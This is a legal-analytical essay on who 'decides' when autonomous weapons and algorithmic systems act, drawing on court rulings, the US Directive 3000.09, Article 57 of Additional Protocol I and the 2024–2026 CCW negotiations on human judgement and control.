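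On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its own trading program, which had supplied most of the orders on the exchange. Those orders dwindled over the next six days. The exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers as possibly unable to repay loans of ether, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price. By then the best price available was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

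Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because of a mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Neither side knew about these trades until they were over, so the Singapore Court of Appeal, in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), examined what the programmer, Boonen, knew when he wrote the program. It asked whether he knew or ought to have known that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit that.

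The majority accepted the trial judge's finding that he had not. Boonen had set the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he thought a trade at that price unlikely. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract. (The majority also thought that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract, so Quoine's main argument would have failed anyway.)

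Quoine asked the court to imagine the traders meeting face to face just before the trades, when anybody could have seen that the price was absurd. The majority called this artificial, because the parties had chosen to let programs make their contracts and had not reserved a right to check the results. In his dissent, Jonathan Mance asked instead what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. The judges disagreed over whether to judge an automatic act by what someone thought beforehand or by what a person on the spot would have noticed, and a similar question divides Heller from Schwarz and Renic.

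The majority's reason for refusing to imagine a last-minute meeting doesn't apply to weapons. Traders who join an exchange agree to be bound by what the programs do, and can stay away if they dislike the risk. People living in an area that an army searches with loitering munitions have made no such agreement.

### When nobody knows what the program will do

The court relied on the fact that B2C2's program was *deterministic*, which it defined as always producing the same output from the same input. It added that such a program does exactly what its programmer told it to do. Trained software can have the first property without the second. After training, the program that learned to classify anything under a net as a missile launcher may give the same picture the same score every time, although its engineers never told it to attack farmers' lorries and may not know that it will.

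Conversely, a programmer could write a rule that makes a munition choose at random between two radars with equal scores. That program would not be deterministic, but she would know exactly what it might do. A programmer's state of mind is therefore informative to the extent that she understands the program's behaviour, and determinism is only a rough guide to her understanding.

Part of the court's test still works for trained systems, because it concerns a type of mistake. The judges said that programmers "are not expected to be prophets", so Boonen did not need to have foreseen these particular trades. Similarly, an investigator could ask whether engineers knew that their software confused lorries with launchers, without asking whether they foresaw an attack on one farmer. The court also counted anything the programmer or the person running the program learned before the contract was made.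 If an officer hears on Monday that her munitions have hit two lorries under nets and launches more on Tuesday, what she knew by then matters, as well as what the engineers knew a year earlier.

The test works badly when there is no one like Boonen. Hundreds of people may have worked on the training without any of them knowing what rule the software learned. A court that looked only for actual knowledge would find none and might excuse everybody. That approach would also reward an army for not testing its weapons, since its engineers would find out about the lorries through tests.

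*Constructive knowledge*, what a reasonable person in the same position would have known, removes some of that incentive. An engineer who never tested the software on civilian vehicles could hardly claim that its errors were unforeseeable. But if even careful testing had not revealed the problem, the court's question would have no useful answer, and the farmer's family would face Sparrow's responsibility gap.

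### A credit score and a target list

In *Quoine*, programs made the contracts without anyone approving them. In the last of the four cases, a person or another company could refuse to follow the program's output, as an officer can refuse to approve a name on a target list.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives people scores that predict, for example, whether they will repay a loan. After SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman, whom the court called OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal how it weighted the data, which it considered a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information to its partners, who made the decisions.

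Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where national law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests. A German administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether producing a score was itself such a decision, and the Court of Justice ruled on the question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

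The Wiesbaden court worried about a gap in legal protection. If the lender alone made a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain how it had calculated the score. The lender couldn't explain it either, because SCHUFA had never told it. OQ would have no way to find out why she had been turned down.

The Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's view. According to the National Law Review, it held that calculating a score counts as automated decision-making if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court relied here on the Wiesbaden court's statement that, in practice, lenders refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low. Michalsons reports that the case then went back to Wiesbaden for the court there to decide whether German law provided an exception.

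After the ruling, the duty to comply with Article 22 falls on the credit agency "rather than just on the lender", as the lawyer Ruth Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The court treated the agency as responsible for an automated decision, even though the lender made the final choice. It did not hold that a computer had itself decided anything.

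The regulation doesn't cover national security, so it would not govern a military target list such as Lavender's, but the same reasoning is easy to apply. If a program put 500 names on a list and officers approved 490 of them because of their scores, the program's output would count as the decision, despite the officers' signatures, and whoever ran the program would have to justify the scores. The gap that worried the Wiesbaden court could also appear here, because the unit running the program could say that it only supplies information, while the officers could say that they never knew what the scores were based on.

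A high approval rate would not by itself show that officers relied heavily on the program. If they spent hours on independent evidence about each person and still approved 490 names, they might have relied on it very little. The army could test this by giving some officers the same files without the scores. If those officers approved only 300 of the names, the scores had probably made a large difference.

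On the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection commissioner likened AI systems to credit agencies because organisations often use them to prepare decisions, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. This approach is attractive for weapons because it makes more people answerable without excusing anyone. That should ease Robillard's worry about excuses for designers and officers, because a finding that the list was a decision would make the unit that produced it responsible too, while the officer would remain responsible for his signature.

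### One mistaken attack under four rulings

The differences between the rulings are easier to see in a single case. Suppose an officer launches a munition to destroy missile launchers, and its software mistakes a farmer's lorry for one because of the net over its load. The farmer dies. Borrowed for this purpose, the courts' reasoning would give these answers:

| Ruling | What the court had to settle | Who decided to attack the farmer's lorry |
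|---|---|---|
| *Ceballos* | Whether a man was guilty of a shot that his device fired | The officer answers for the attack as her own act, if it was unlawful to leave the choice to a device |
| *Pintarich*, majority | Whether an official had exercised a power | Nobody, because no one reached a conclusion about the lorry |
| *Pintarich*, Kerr's dissent | The same | The army, because she was doing her ordinary job and outsiders would see the attack as the army's |
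| *Quoine* | Whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake | The court would ask what the programmers and the officer knew about this type of error |
| *SCHUFA* | Whether producing a score triggers duties to the person scored | Whoever runs the software makes an automated decision, because the attack depends on its score |

These answers conflict less than they seem to, because the courts attached different consequences to them. Ceballos faced punishment, Pintarich wanted to hold an agency to its letter, Quoine wanted to get out of a contract, and OQ wanted an explanation. A legal system could consistently hold that no one "decided" to attack this farmer, as the *Pintarich* majority used the word, that the officer is still legally responsible for his death, and that the unit running the software must explain the score to his family.

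The rulings give Heller some support, since none of the courts held a device or program itself responsible. But they don't support his further inference that because the machine did not decide, a human decided to kill. Two of the judges in *Pintarich* found that neither the computer system nor any official had decided to cancel the interest. In *Ceballos*, the court held a man responsible for the shot while objecting that nobody had been there to decide whether to fire it.

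## United States rules: whose judgement the law of war requires

Courts usually ask who decided something after it has gone wrong. Since 2012, the US Department of Defense has tried to settle part of that question in advance, through a directive on how much room its weapons must leave for human judgement. Its lawyers also hold that the law of war has never required weapons to make judgements, because its duties fall on people. Heller would agree. This position leaves open when those people must exercise their judgement, and whether they may finish doing so before the weapon is launched.

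### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually known as Directive 3000.09, replaced the 2012 version in January 2023. An official called the new text "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon website.

The directive sorts weapons by whether a person picked the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a particular model of tank does not. If the operator has chosen only the model, the weapon is autonomous. The department's rules therefore distinguish between a class of targets and its members, a distinction missing from Heller's rule-execution argument.

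If American forces used the following systems, the definitions would probably sort them like this:

| System | Status under the directive | Special review by senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| Mark 46 torpedo fired at a sonar contact | Semi-autonomous | No |
| CAPTOR mine | Not covered, because the directive excludes mines | No |
| Phalanx gun defending a crewed ship against missiles, with an operator who can stop it | Autonomous but supervised | No |
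| Harpy searching for any enemy radar | Autonomous | Yes |
| Sentry gun that fires at people by itself | Autonomous | Yes, even if a soldier can stop it |
| Lavender | Not covered, because it isn't a weapon | No |

Oddly, neither CAPTOR nor Lavender would need the review, though no weapon could leave the choice of a particular submarine more open than CAPTOR does, and Lavender may have done more than any sentry gun to determine who died. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic adds that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

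Engineers must design every weapon the directive covers so that its users can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department doesn't define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises it for keeping the phrase from 2012 without clarifying it. The vagueness is somewhat useful, because switching on a Phalanx in an empty ocean takes less judgement than bombing a street. But the phrase doesn't require a person to judge each target, or to judge at the moment of firing. A general could reasonably think it's enough for someone to choose the class of targets, the area and the hours.

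Strictly, the phrase concerns only what the weapon makes possible. A separate clause requires those who authorise or operate the weapon to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff conduct the senior review before a weapon enters formal development. They review it again before the forces may use it, with a different under secretary taking the place of one of the first two. Among other things, they verify that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, that its design accounts for the risk to anything that isn't a target, and that it will finish its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must stop or get further input from an operator. If engineers later make substantial changes to the software or the intended targets, the officials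 must review the weapon again. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

These officials judge a type of weapon for a type of use, so they are even further from the eventual victim than the officer who launches a weapon. They also accept that the weapon will sometimes go wrong. The Department of Defense calls an attack on a target that commanders and operators did not intend an *unintended engagement*, and requires designers to reduce the risk of one to "acceptable levels", not the lowest possible level. The munition that destroyed a weather radar would be an example. The term better describes an attack whose risk a human accepted than one that a human decided to make.

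### Changes in 2026

The 2023 directive may already be out of date. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the secretary of war (his administration's name for the defence secretary) 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thinks the memorandum could signal a major change in policy. The firm dates the memorandum to 5 June, which makes the deadline 3 September, but it is unclear whether the secretary met that deadline.

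The armed forces had already revised their doctrine on choosing targets in April, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The unpublished text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That could be consistent with the doctrine, since the official was describing the present. But the 2023 directive does not require that a human stay in the loop. Around the end of September, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a four-star command for autonomous warfare, partly to deal with purchasing that lags behind the technology, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

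Congress may add its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved some. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a law that gives a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon engages, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for defences that must react faster. In five seconds, a supervisor could stop something obviously wrong but could not weigh civilian harm against military advantage from scratch. By comparison, an Israeli officer said he spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender.

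### Duties that fall on people

The department's *Law of War Manual*, which its lawyers first published in 2015, explains why American officials see no legal bar to a weapon that can't judge. In their view, the rules on distinction and proportionality impose obligations on people, and since an object can't have obligations, the law doesn't require a weapon to determine whether its target is a military objective. The person who uses a weapon that selects its own targets must not attack if she expects excessive harm to civilians. She may also have to take more precautions than a simpler weapon would require, such as monitoring the autonomous weapon or fitting a timer that switches it off.

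This is a good answer to the objection that a robot can't apply the rule of proportionality, since nobody expects an artillery shell to apply it either. But it is less permissive than it sounds, because a person must still make the determination. An officer who doesn't know what is in the area can't estimate the harm to civilians there, so by the manual's own reasoning she should not launch the weapon.

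Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol also addresses people. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The article places the precautions before launch on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It also says an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" once the problem "becomes apparent", but it doesn't specify who must cancel or to whom the problem must become apparent. When the protocol was adopted in 1977, diplomats could usually assume that a pilot or gunner would be there to notice.

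### One attack, before and after launch

Suppose an officer wants to destroy a mobile air-defence radar somewhere in a valley, because her own side's aircraft will cross it at noon. At nine o'clock she launches a loitering munition that will search for up to two hours and dive on the first thing that emits the radar's signal. Before launch, she and her staff have to judge:

- whether anything civilian in the valley emits a similar signal
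- how many civilians are likely to be near the radar when the munition finds it
- how much the attack would help the noon flight, and whether the expected harm would be excessive in comparison
- whether a different weapon or a shorter search would put fewer people at risk

She can do all of this at nine. At 9.40, a bus full of refugees breaks down beside the radar. At 10.15, headquarters calls off the noon flight, so destroying the radar would now achieve very little. At 10.30, the munition finds the radar.

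If she has a video link, she can see the bus and must call off the attack. But no camera would show her that the flight has been cancelled, so somebody at headquarters has to tell her. A munition that could recognise buses perfectly would have the same difficulty, because the target's value has changed for reasons unrelated to the valley.

Without a link, the bus never becomes apparent to anyone, so a lawyer could argue that the duty to cancel never arises. The cancelled flight does become apparent, but nobody can act on it. An army should not be able to escape the duty by leaving out the radio. The better view is that she had to deal with the problem before launch. Article 57 required her to take all feasible precautions in choosing a weapon, and that included the choice of a munition nobody could recall. Even if enemy jamming made every link useless, she had to allow for the chance that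 civilians would turn up.

She could estimate the risk. If groups of refugees pass the radar at random, about once every ten hours on average, the chance that at least one group arrives during a two-hour search is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. For a 15-minute search, it is about 2.5%. A short timer can therefore partly replace a recall button.

But nobody has judged whether to attack the radar with this bus beside it. Whether Article 57 requires that judgement depends partly on what counts as "an attack". If the attack began at nine and ended with the explosion, the officer decided upon it, and her duties are clear. If the attack was the dive at 10.30, no person decided upon it in the ordinary sense, and it is hard to say who has the duties of those who decide. The manual's approach suits the first reading, which is sensible for a two-hour flight with one warhead but would be strained for a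 machine that patrolled the valley for a month and struck 30 targets.

### The duty to keep deciding

Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti think a judgement made in advance is not enough. Lieblich's talk to government experts in Geneva, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* (2016), based the case on an analogy with peacetime officials. Modern wars often set an advanced army against armed groups in places where no working government can protect civilians. The army then has an administration's kind of power over individuals, and Lieblich argues that it should accept some of an administration's duties.

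One of these is the duty not to *fetter* discretion. An official whom the law trusts to use discretion must consider each case and may not bind himself in advance. He owes this to the people affected, and he can't foresee enough cases to write a rule that works well for all of them. Article 57 demands "constant care" to spare civilians, and Lieblich reads this as the same duty in wartime. A commander has to exercise discretion when planning an attack and throughout it, up to the last moment before somebody pulls the trigger.

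An autonomous weapon can't do this for her. Lieblich puts "decisions" in quotation marks when he writes about machines, because the algorithm applies what people settled earlier. Heller shares this premise but infers that people made the decision, whereas Lieblich and Benvenisti infer that people stopped deciding too soon. The premise can't show who is right, because they disagree about whether a decision about a class is enough.

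Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two defenders of these weapons, argued that humans still exercise discretion, but earlier, when they program or deploy the system. Lieblich replies that this describes the problem without solving it. He argues that a commander who can't predict what the weapon will do hasn't exercised discretion over it, while a weapon she can predict exactly is too simple to satisfy the law's complex standards. Programming the weapon to freeze in complex situations wouldn't help, because recognising that a situation is complex also takes discretion.

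The dilemma leaves out the possibility that a simple weapon can be good enough in a simple place, as CAPTOR was in deep water, because the location itself excludes most things the weapon shouldn't attack. Lieblich answers that even where only combatants are present, an attacker has to notice whether one of them is wounded or has surrendered, so some discretion must remain. This answer works for a sentry gun, but it hardly applies to a Phalanx gun shooting at a missile, since the target can't be wounded and nobody may be near it.

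The analogy with officials also leaves room for fixed policies. One case Lieblich cites, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, concerned a company that had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The British government refused it an investment grant because officials had a policy of paying nothing for items under £25. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, holding that officials could follow a fixed policy as long as they were willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

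So administrative law allows rules made in advance, provided that someone will consider cases the rules don't fit. That makes Lieblich's objection narrower but arguably stronger. The officer's rule about radars may be an excellent policy, but the refugees have a new reason for an exception, and with no link to the munition, nobody can consider it.

He also asks whether states would let machines make such decisions about their own citizens, and points to a European directive of 1995. The directive contained an earlier version of the rule on automated decisions that OQ relied on against the German credit agency, so the comparison is still relevant. It would be strange to protect people more from an automated loan refusal than from an automated missile strike, though a state at war can reply that an enemy is not in the position of a loan applicant.

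Lieblich objects to today's machines because they lack what he calls true discretion and so don't decide. His objection would no longer apply if engineers built a weapon that really weighed each case. Asaro would still forbid that weapon, because he wants a human to decide.

### How much of the law depends on what one can see

Heller answers that critics exaggerate how much judgement the law of war demands. He argues that most of its central rules use paired categories, such as combatant and civilian, or fighting and surrendering, and that soldiers sort people into them by visible behaviour. An enemy in uniform is a lawful target even if he has no intention of fighting. A soldier who wants to surrender hasn't done so until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. Heller calls this the law's "machine logic" and thinks it enables frightened people to obey the law. He argues that soldiers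 would break the law far more often if they had to judge what others were thinking, because people are terrible at it.

The criminal lawyer Marta Bo replied that distinction and proportionality require "more than object recognition and classification". In passages that Heller quotes, she points out that many states think it hard to train a system to recognise people who are wounded, surrendering or no longer taking part in the fighting. She also doubts that a system's test score predicts much about its performance on the next battlefield. Schwarz and Renic object to breaking the law down into cognitive tasks at all. They say this "stacks the odds in favour of machine logics", when the law's drafters designed it with human capacities and limitations in mind.

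Heller is persuasive about distinction in ordinary cases. Bo gives telling a pickup truck from a tank as an example of a hard task, and Heller fairly asks what is uniquely human about that. He also accepts that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns. He thinks doubts about testing machines apply to soldiers too, since no exercise can give a recruit a realistic fear of death, and that an army can test a machine in many more situations because it doesn't need sleep.

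But his account covers much less of Article 57. He says that a tank carrying wounded soldiers remains a lawful target "subject to proportionality", and most of the difficulty lies in judging proportionality. In the valley, a camera could show the radar and the bus, but not the military value of the noon flight, that headquarters had called it off, or how many refugee casualties would be too many. Even distinction sometimes depends on more than appearances, because an ordinary building can become a military objective if the enemy intends to use it for military purposes.

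Heller's test requires only that the machine comply at least as well as soldiers do, so the result can depend on the mixture of easy and hard cases. In a hypothetical set of 100 encounters, a visible category settles 90 and the other 10 need judgement. If the machine gets 1% of the easy cases and half of the hard ones wrong, while a soldier gets 5% and 20% wrong, the machine averages 5.9 errors and the soldier 6.5. The machine therefore passes the test, although it does worse than the soldier on the hard cases.

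| Who handles the encounters | Mistakes in 90 easy cases | Mistakes in 10 hard cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.9 | 5 | 5.9 |
| Soldier | 4.5 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Machine for the easy cases, soldier for the hard ones | 0.9 | 2 | 2.9 |

The machine would pass Heller's test even though it did much worse than the soldier wherever judgement mattered. The division of labour in the last row is clearly best, which supports Bo's remark that the real question is how armies will combine people and machines, not which of them is better. But someone or something has to sort the easy cases from the hard ones. If the machine does the sorting and mistakes a hard case for an easy one, the soldier never sees that case. Lieblich's point about freezing in complex situations applies most strongly here.

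Schwarz and Renic's objection is harder to assess. They are right that the people who wrote the law had human beings in mind, but this doesn't show which parts of the law only a human can apply. Legislators had human drivers in mind when they wrote traffic laws, too. Heller has some grounds for complaining that his critics assert the need for human judgement more often than they explain it.

### The freedom not to attack

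In *Programmed to Obey*, an article in the *Columbia Human Rights Law Review*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) try to explain it in a way that would hold even if the machines were perfectly accurate. They accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may follow the law of war better than soldiers do. But they point out that the law permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them, so people can do less than the law allows. They argue that autonomous weapons would systematically use all the force the law authorises.

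Soldiers who meet 1,000 enemies they may lawfully kill might let 100 of them go, out of pity or because killing them seemed pointless. A flawless machine would attack all 1,000. Killing the extra 100 would break no rule, so it wouldn't count against the machine on Heller's test, which counts violations.

Shany and Shereshevsky add a legal argument to Leveringhaus's earlier moral one about a person's chance to refuse. They regard the freedom to hold back as part of human dignity. They find some support for requiring human control in the general principles of the law of war, but more in human rights law. When the two conflict in wartime, lawyers normally apply the principle of *lex specialis*, under which the more specialised law prevails, and they normally take that to be the law of war. Shany and Shereshevsky suggest giving human rights law priority on this point, because nobody foresaw the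 problem when states wrote down the law of war.

The suggestion is ingenious, but the main human rights treaties weren't written with autonomous weapons in mind either, and "dignity" is hardly more specific than Article 57. In 1996 the International Court of Justice also advised that whether a killing in war is arbitrary, and so violates the right to life, depends on the law of war. The United States has long denied that its main human rights treaty binds it outside its territory, so the argument probably wouldn't change American policy.

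An army could also program its weapons not to attack retreating soldiers, for example. That restraint would be a human choice to do less than the law allows, and it might spare more people than soldiers acting out of pity would. But it would spare people only as members of a class, so a rule about retreating soldiers would not protect the plainly lost seventeen-year-old at the Korean border.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

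In 2026 the dispute over who decides came to include the companies that make the software. The Pentagon had reportedly been using Claude, Anthropic's language model, inside the Maven Smart System, which helps analysts find targets. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using the model in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic sued the Trump administration in March. By 1 October, an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to a headline on C4ISRNET.

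Anthropic and the department disagree less about machines than one might expect. Anthropic argued that current models weren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, not that such weapons would always be wrong. The department insists that humans remain in charge. If it had no plan to use Claude in such weapons, accepting the ban would have had little immediate effect, but the department would have given up an option that, according to the April doctrine, the forces may need.

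"Any lawful purpose" also allows more than it may seem to, because according to the manual, the law doesn't require a weapon to judge its targets, and the 2023 directive permits fully autonomous weapons that pass review. The department can rewrite the directive, or waive the review, without asking Congress. A fixed ban in a contract would have stayed the same even if the directive changed.

The White House has since written the government's position into the June memorandum. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system the forces depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. Crowell & Moring reads this as aimed at companies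 that want to limit how the government uses their products. That reading goes somewhat further than the text, since a contract clause can forbid a use without physically stopping it, but the government could probably treat such a clause as an attempt to prevent use.

The government's side has a serious argument. Article 57 places duties on those who plan or decide upon an attack, and Anthropic's staff do neither. If a company could switch off a system during a battle, it would be interfering with commanders who answer for the result and whom voters can at least indirectly remove. The memorandum therefore refers to an "unbroken chain of command".

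But an officer in that chain can judge an attack only as well as she understands her weapon. Suppose a company's tests show that its model mistakes ambulances for army lorries 3% of the time at dusk, and the company therefore refuses to supply it for autonomous attacks. The officer still decides whether to launch an attack at dusk, and the refusal may be her only warning of the problem unless the department has run the same tests and given her the results.

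## The Geneva talks: how governments have worded the human role

American diplomats have taken their lawyers' view of the law of war to Geneva, where governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. These weapons include mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Many states want to add a protocol on autonomous weapons.

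The convention's 128 parties act by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. This favours loose wording, because a phrase about human control has to suit Russia, Austria and the United States at the same time. States can all accept such a phrase and find out only when a specific case arises what each of them meant by it.

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts tried to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument" without settling whether the instrument would be legally binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, said it had met formally for 30 days, according to a machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

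### Responsibility for decisions

In 2019 the convention's parties endorsed 11 guiding principles. One is that people must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Another is that policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology. Heller and most of his critics could accept both, because the principle on responsibility doesn't specify who makes the decisions. An officer could answer for a machine's decision, just as a minister answers for decisions that junior officials make.

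The expert group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, is more specific. Under it, states and individuals remain responsible for "their decisions with regard to LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapon systems). The word "their" makes the decisions human ones, which fits Heller's view better, but it also narrows what people answer for. If an officer launches munitions at enemy radars and one destroys a weather radar, she can say that destroying it wasn't her decision.

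The draft also rules out transferring responsibility to a machine. This doesn't guarantee that any person is responsible, and in Sparrow's responsibility gap nobody is. Another clause requires states to "ensure individual accountability", but they haven't agreed on how. A week after the group adopted its report, France said the practical implementation of accountability was among the matters still missing.

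### "Human control" and "human judgement"

Article 36, a British campaign group, put forward the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. People can want such control without thinking that a machine decides anything, just as a driver wants control of a car. The word "meaningful" is harder to define. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots calls users' functional understanding of a weapon a key component of meaningful human control. By that standard, an officer lacks such control of a munition if she doesn't know that its software treats anything under a net as a missile launcher.

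The December draft has "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. Like the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", this leaves the amount to the circumstances, but the draft also lists measures that states should take:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks
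- prevent it from significantly changing the parameters of its mission without human intervention, including by learning during use
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself
- keep it within a defined perimeter and restrict it to military objects

Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the American delegation refused the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations thought the proposed phrase too weak to protect civilians. Varella works for an organisation that campaigns for a ban, but her account fits the American view that the law requires people to judge carefully but does not require control as such.

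An attack can involve human judgment without human control. Suppose an officer studies recent photographs of a valley, concludes that no civilians live there, and launches a munition that will search until its fuel runs out. She has judged in good faith and taken some care, but if she has overlooked a village, nothing limits what the munition can do there. A requirement of control would concern how long the munition can search and how it can be stopped, as well as how carefully she studied the photographs.

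The United States resisted the word "control", but Russia was willing to use it. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that human control is an important element in complying with the law, but it opposed any common standard and said each state should choose its own forms and methods. Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control. Some states objected that the law of war contains no concept of human control, and Pakistan replied that a safeguard should be judged by whether it meets the challenges of this century, not by whether its wording is old.

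By September the order of the words seems to have changed too. The United States welcomed the adopted paragraphs on "control and human judgment", and Türkiye used the same order. The automatic transcript has the chair saying "controlling human judgment", presumably a mishearing of this phrase. The December draft had "human judgement and control", where "human" naturally describes both nouns. In the later order, "human" need not describe "control", so a timer or software could supply the control while a person supplies the judgement. Italy still spoke of "human judgment and control" and added that people can exercise them directly or indirectly.

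"Indirectly" is perhaps the broadest word. It could cover an officer who chooses the target profile and the search area and has no contact with the munition afterwards. Heller and his critics could both accept the word, though they disagree about whether deciding in advance is enough. Türkiye stated for the record that it reads the references to control and human judgement as creating no new legal standard and not requiring constant direct control throughout a weapon's use.

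### "Identify, select and engage"

The definition of the weapons comes closer to attributing decisions to machines. The December draft covers a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The group dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December, according to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Aurel Sari, the Exeter professor of international law who wrote it, finds it striking that the group debated the verbs for two years without settling what selecting a target consists of.

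Adding a verb can narrow the definition. If a weapon must do all three things alone to meet the definition, a government might add an operator who glances at a shape on a screen and confirms that it is a vehicle. Because the operator helped identify the target, the government could claim that the weapon falls outside the definition, even if software then picks one of 20 vehicles and destroys it. Sari would therefore drop "identify" and treat it as part of selecting. Nigeria, which attended as an observer, supported the three verbs and called the definition clear and technologically neutral, according to a United Nations transcript. The Red Cross urged states not to narrow the definition but didn't ask for different verbs.

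On the afternoon of 4 September, before the group adopted its report, in den Bosch read out how it understood the definition, which had become paragraph 25. A United Nations transcript records that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description. The group had considered proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. This matters for a sentry gun with an automatic mode. If the gun can select and engage people by itself, it seems to fall under the definition even if its makers designed it mainly for remote control. (Outsiders would still have to find out whether the mode exists, which they never managed to do for the SGR-A1.)

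The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they have chosen only a category, "the system itself determines" which objects in it to attack, and the weapon still falls within the definition. The Pentagon's directive makes the same distinction, which may help explain why the American delegation was so pleased with a definition that it said had "long eluded us".

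A Harpy that searches for any enemy radar is therefore covered, while the CBU-105 bomb probably isn't.

The chair's phrase implies that the weapon decides only in the sense of selection, which Heller accepts. But the phrase limits how a government can use his argument, because a defence ministry can't exclude its munition from the definition by pointing out that people wrote all the targeting rules. The December draft had also stated explicitly that a weapon still meets the definition when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.

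### Whether a person must assess each target

The December draft's clause on legal obligations could have settled much more than the definition. It refers to "assessment of legal obligations by a human", particularly regarding the effects of the three functions. If a human has to assess every target, a weapon that picks its own target cannot satisfy the clause.

Sari argues that it can't mean this. He says an attacker's duty to verify a target includes gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the target so classified. Before launching a Harpy, people can classify hostile radars as military objectives and set the confidence required for a match. But they can't confirm that a particular signal comes from such a radar, because the munition hasn't detected a signal yet. In his example, classifying mobile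 rocket launchers as military objectives doesn't show that the object on the sensor isn't an ice-cream van.

So if the law reserved every legal determination for people, no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful, and a text that allowed some of them would make no sense. Sari concludes that a human must answer for the legal assessment, but that a machine may do part of it, provided the operator can anticipate how the machine will do so and account for it afterwards.

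The Red Cross takes a stricter view. In the position paper that Sari criticises, it says legal determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". It considers an attack to begin when someone activates the weapon, so whoever does so must be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, whatever triggers the strike.

This is more workable than Sari allows, at least in simple surroundings. The people who laid a CAPTOR mine in deep water could reasonably judge, before anything had passed, that whatever set it off would be a lawful target. Nobody could be as confident about a valley with a road through it, so the Red Cross wants strict limits on place and time. But Sari has found a real tension in the Red Cross's position. The Red Cross also says that attackers must keep gathering and evaluating information during an attack, as far as feasible, but once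 they launch a munition with no radio link, only the munition can do this.

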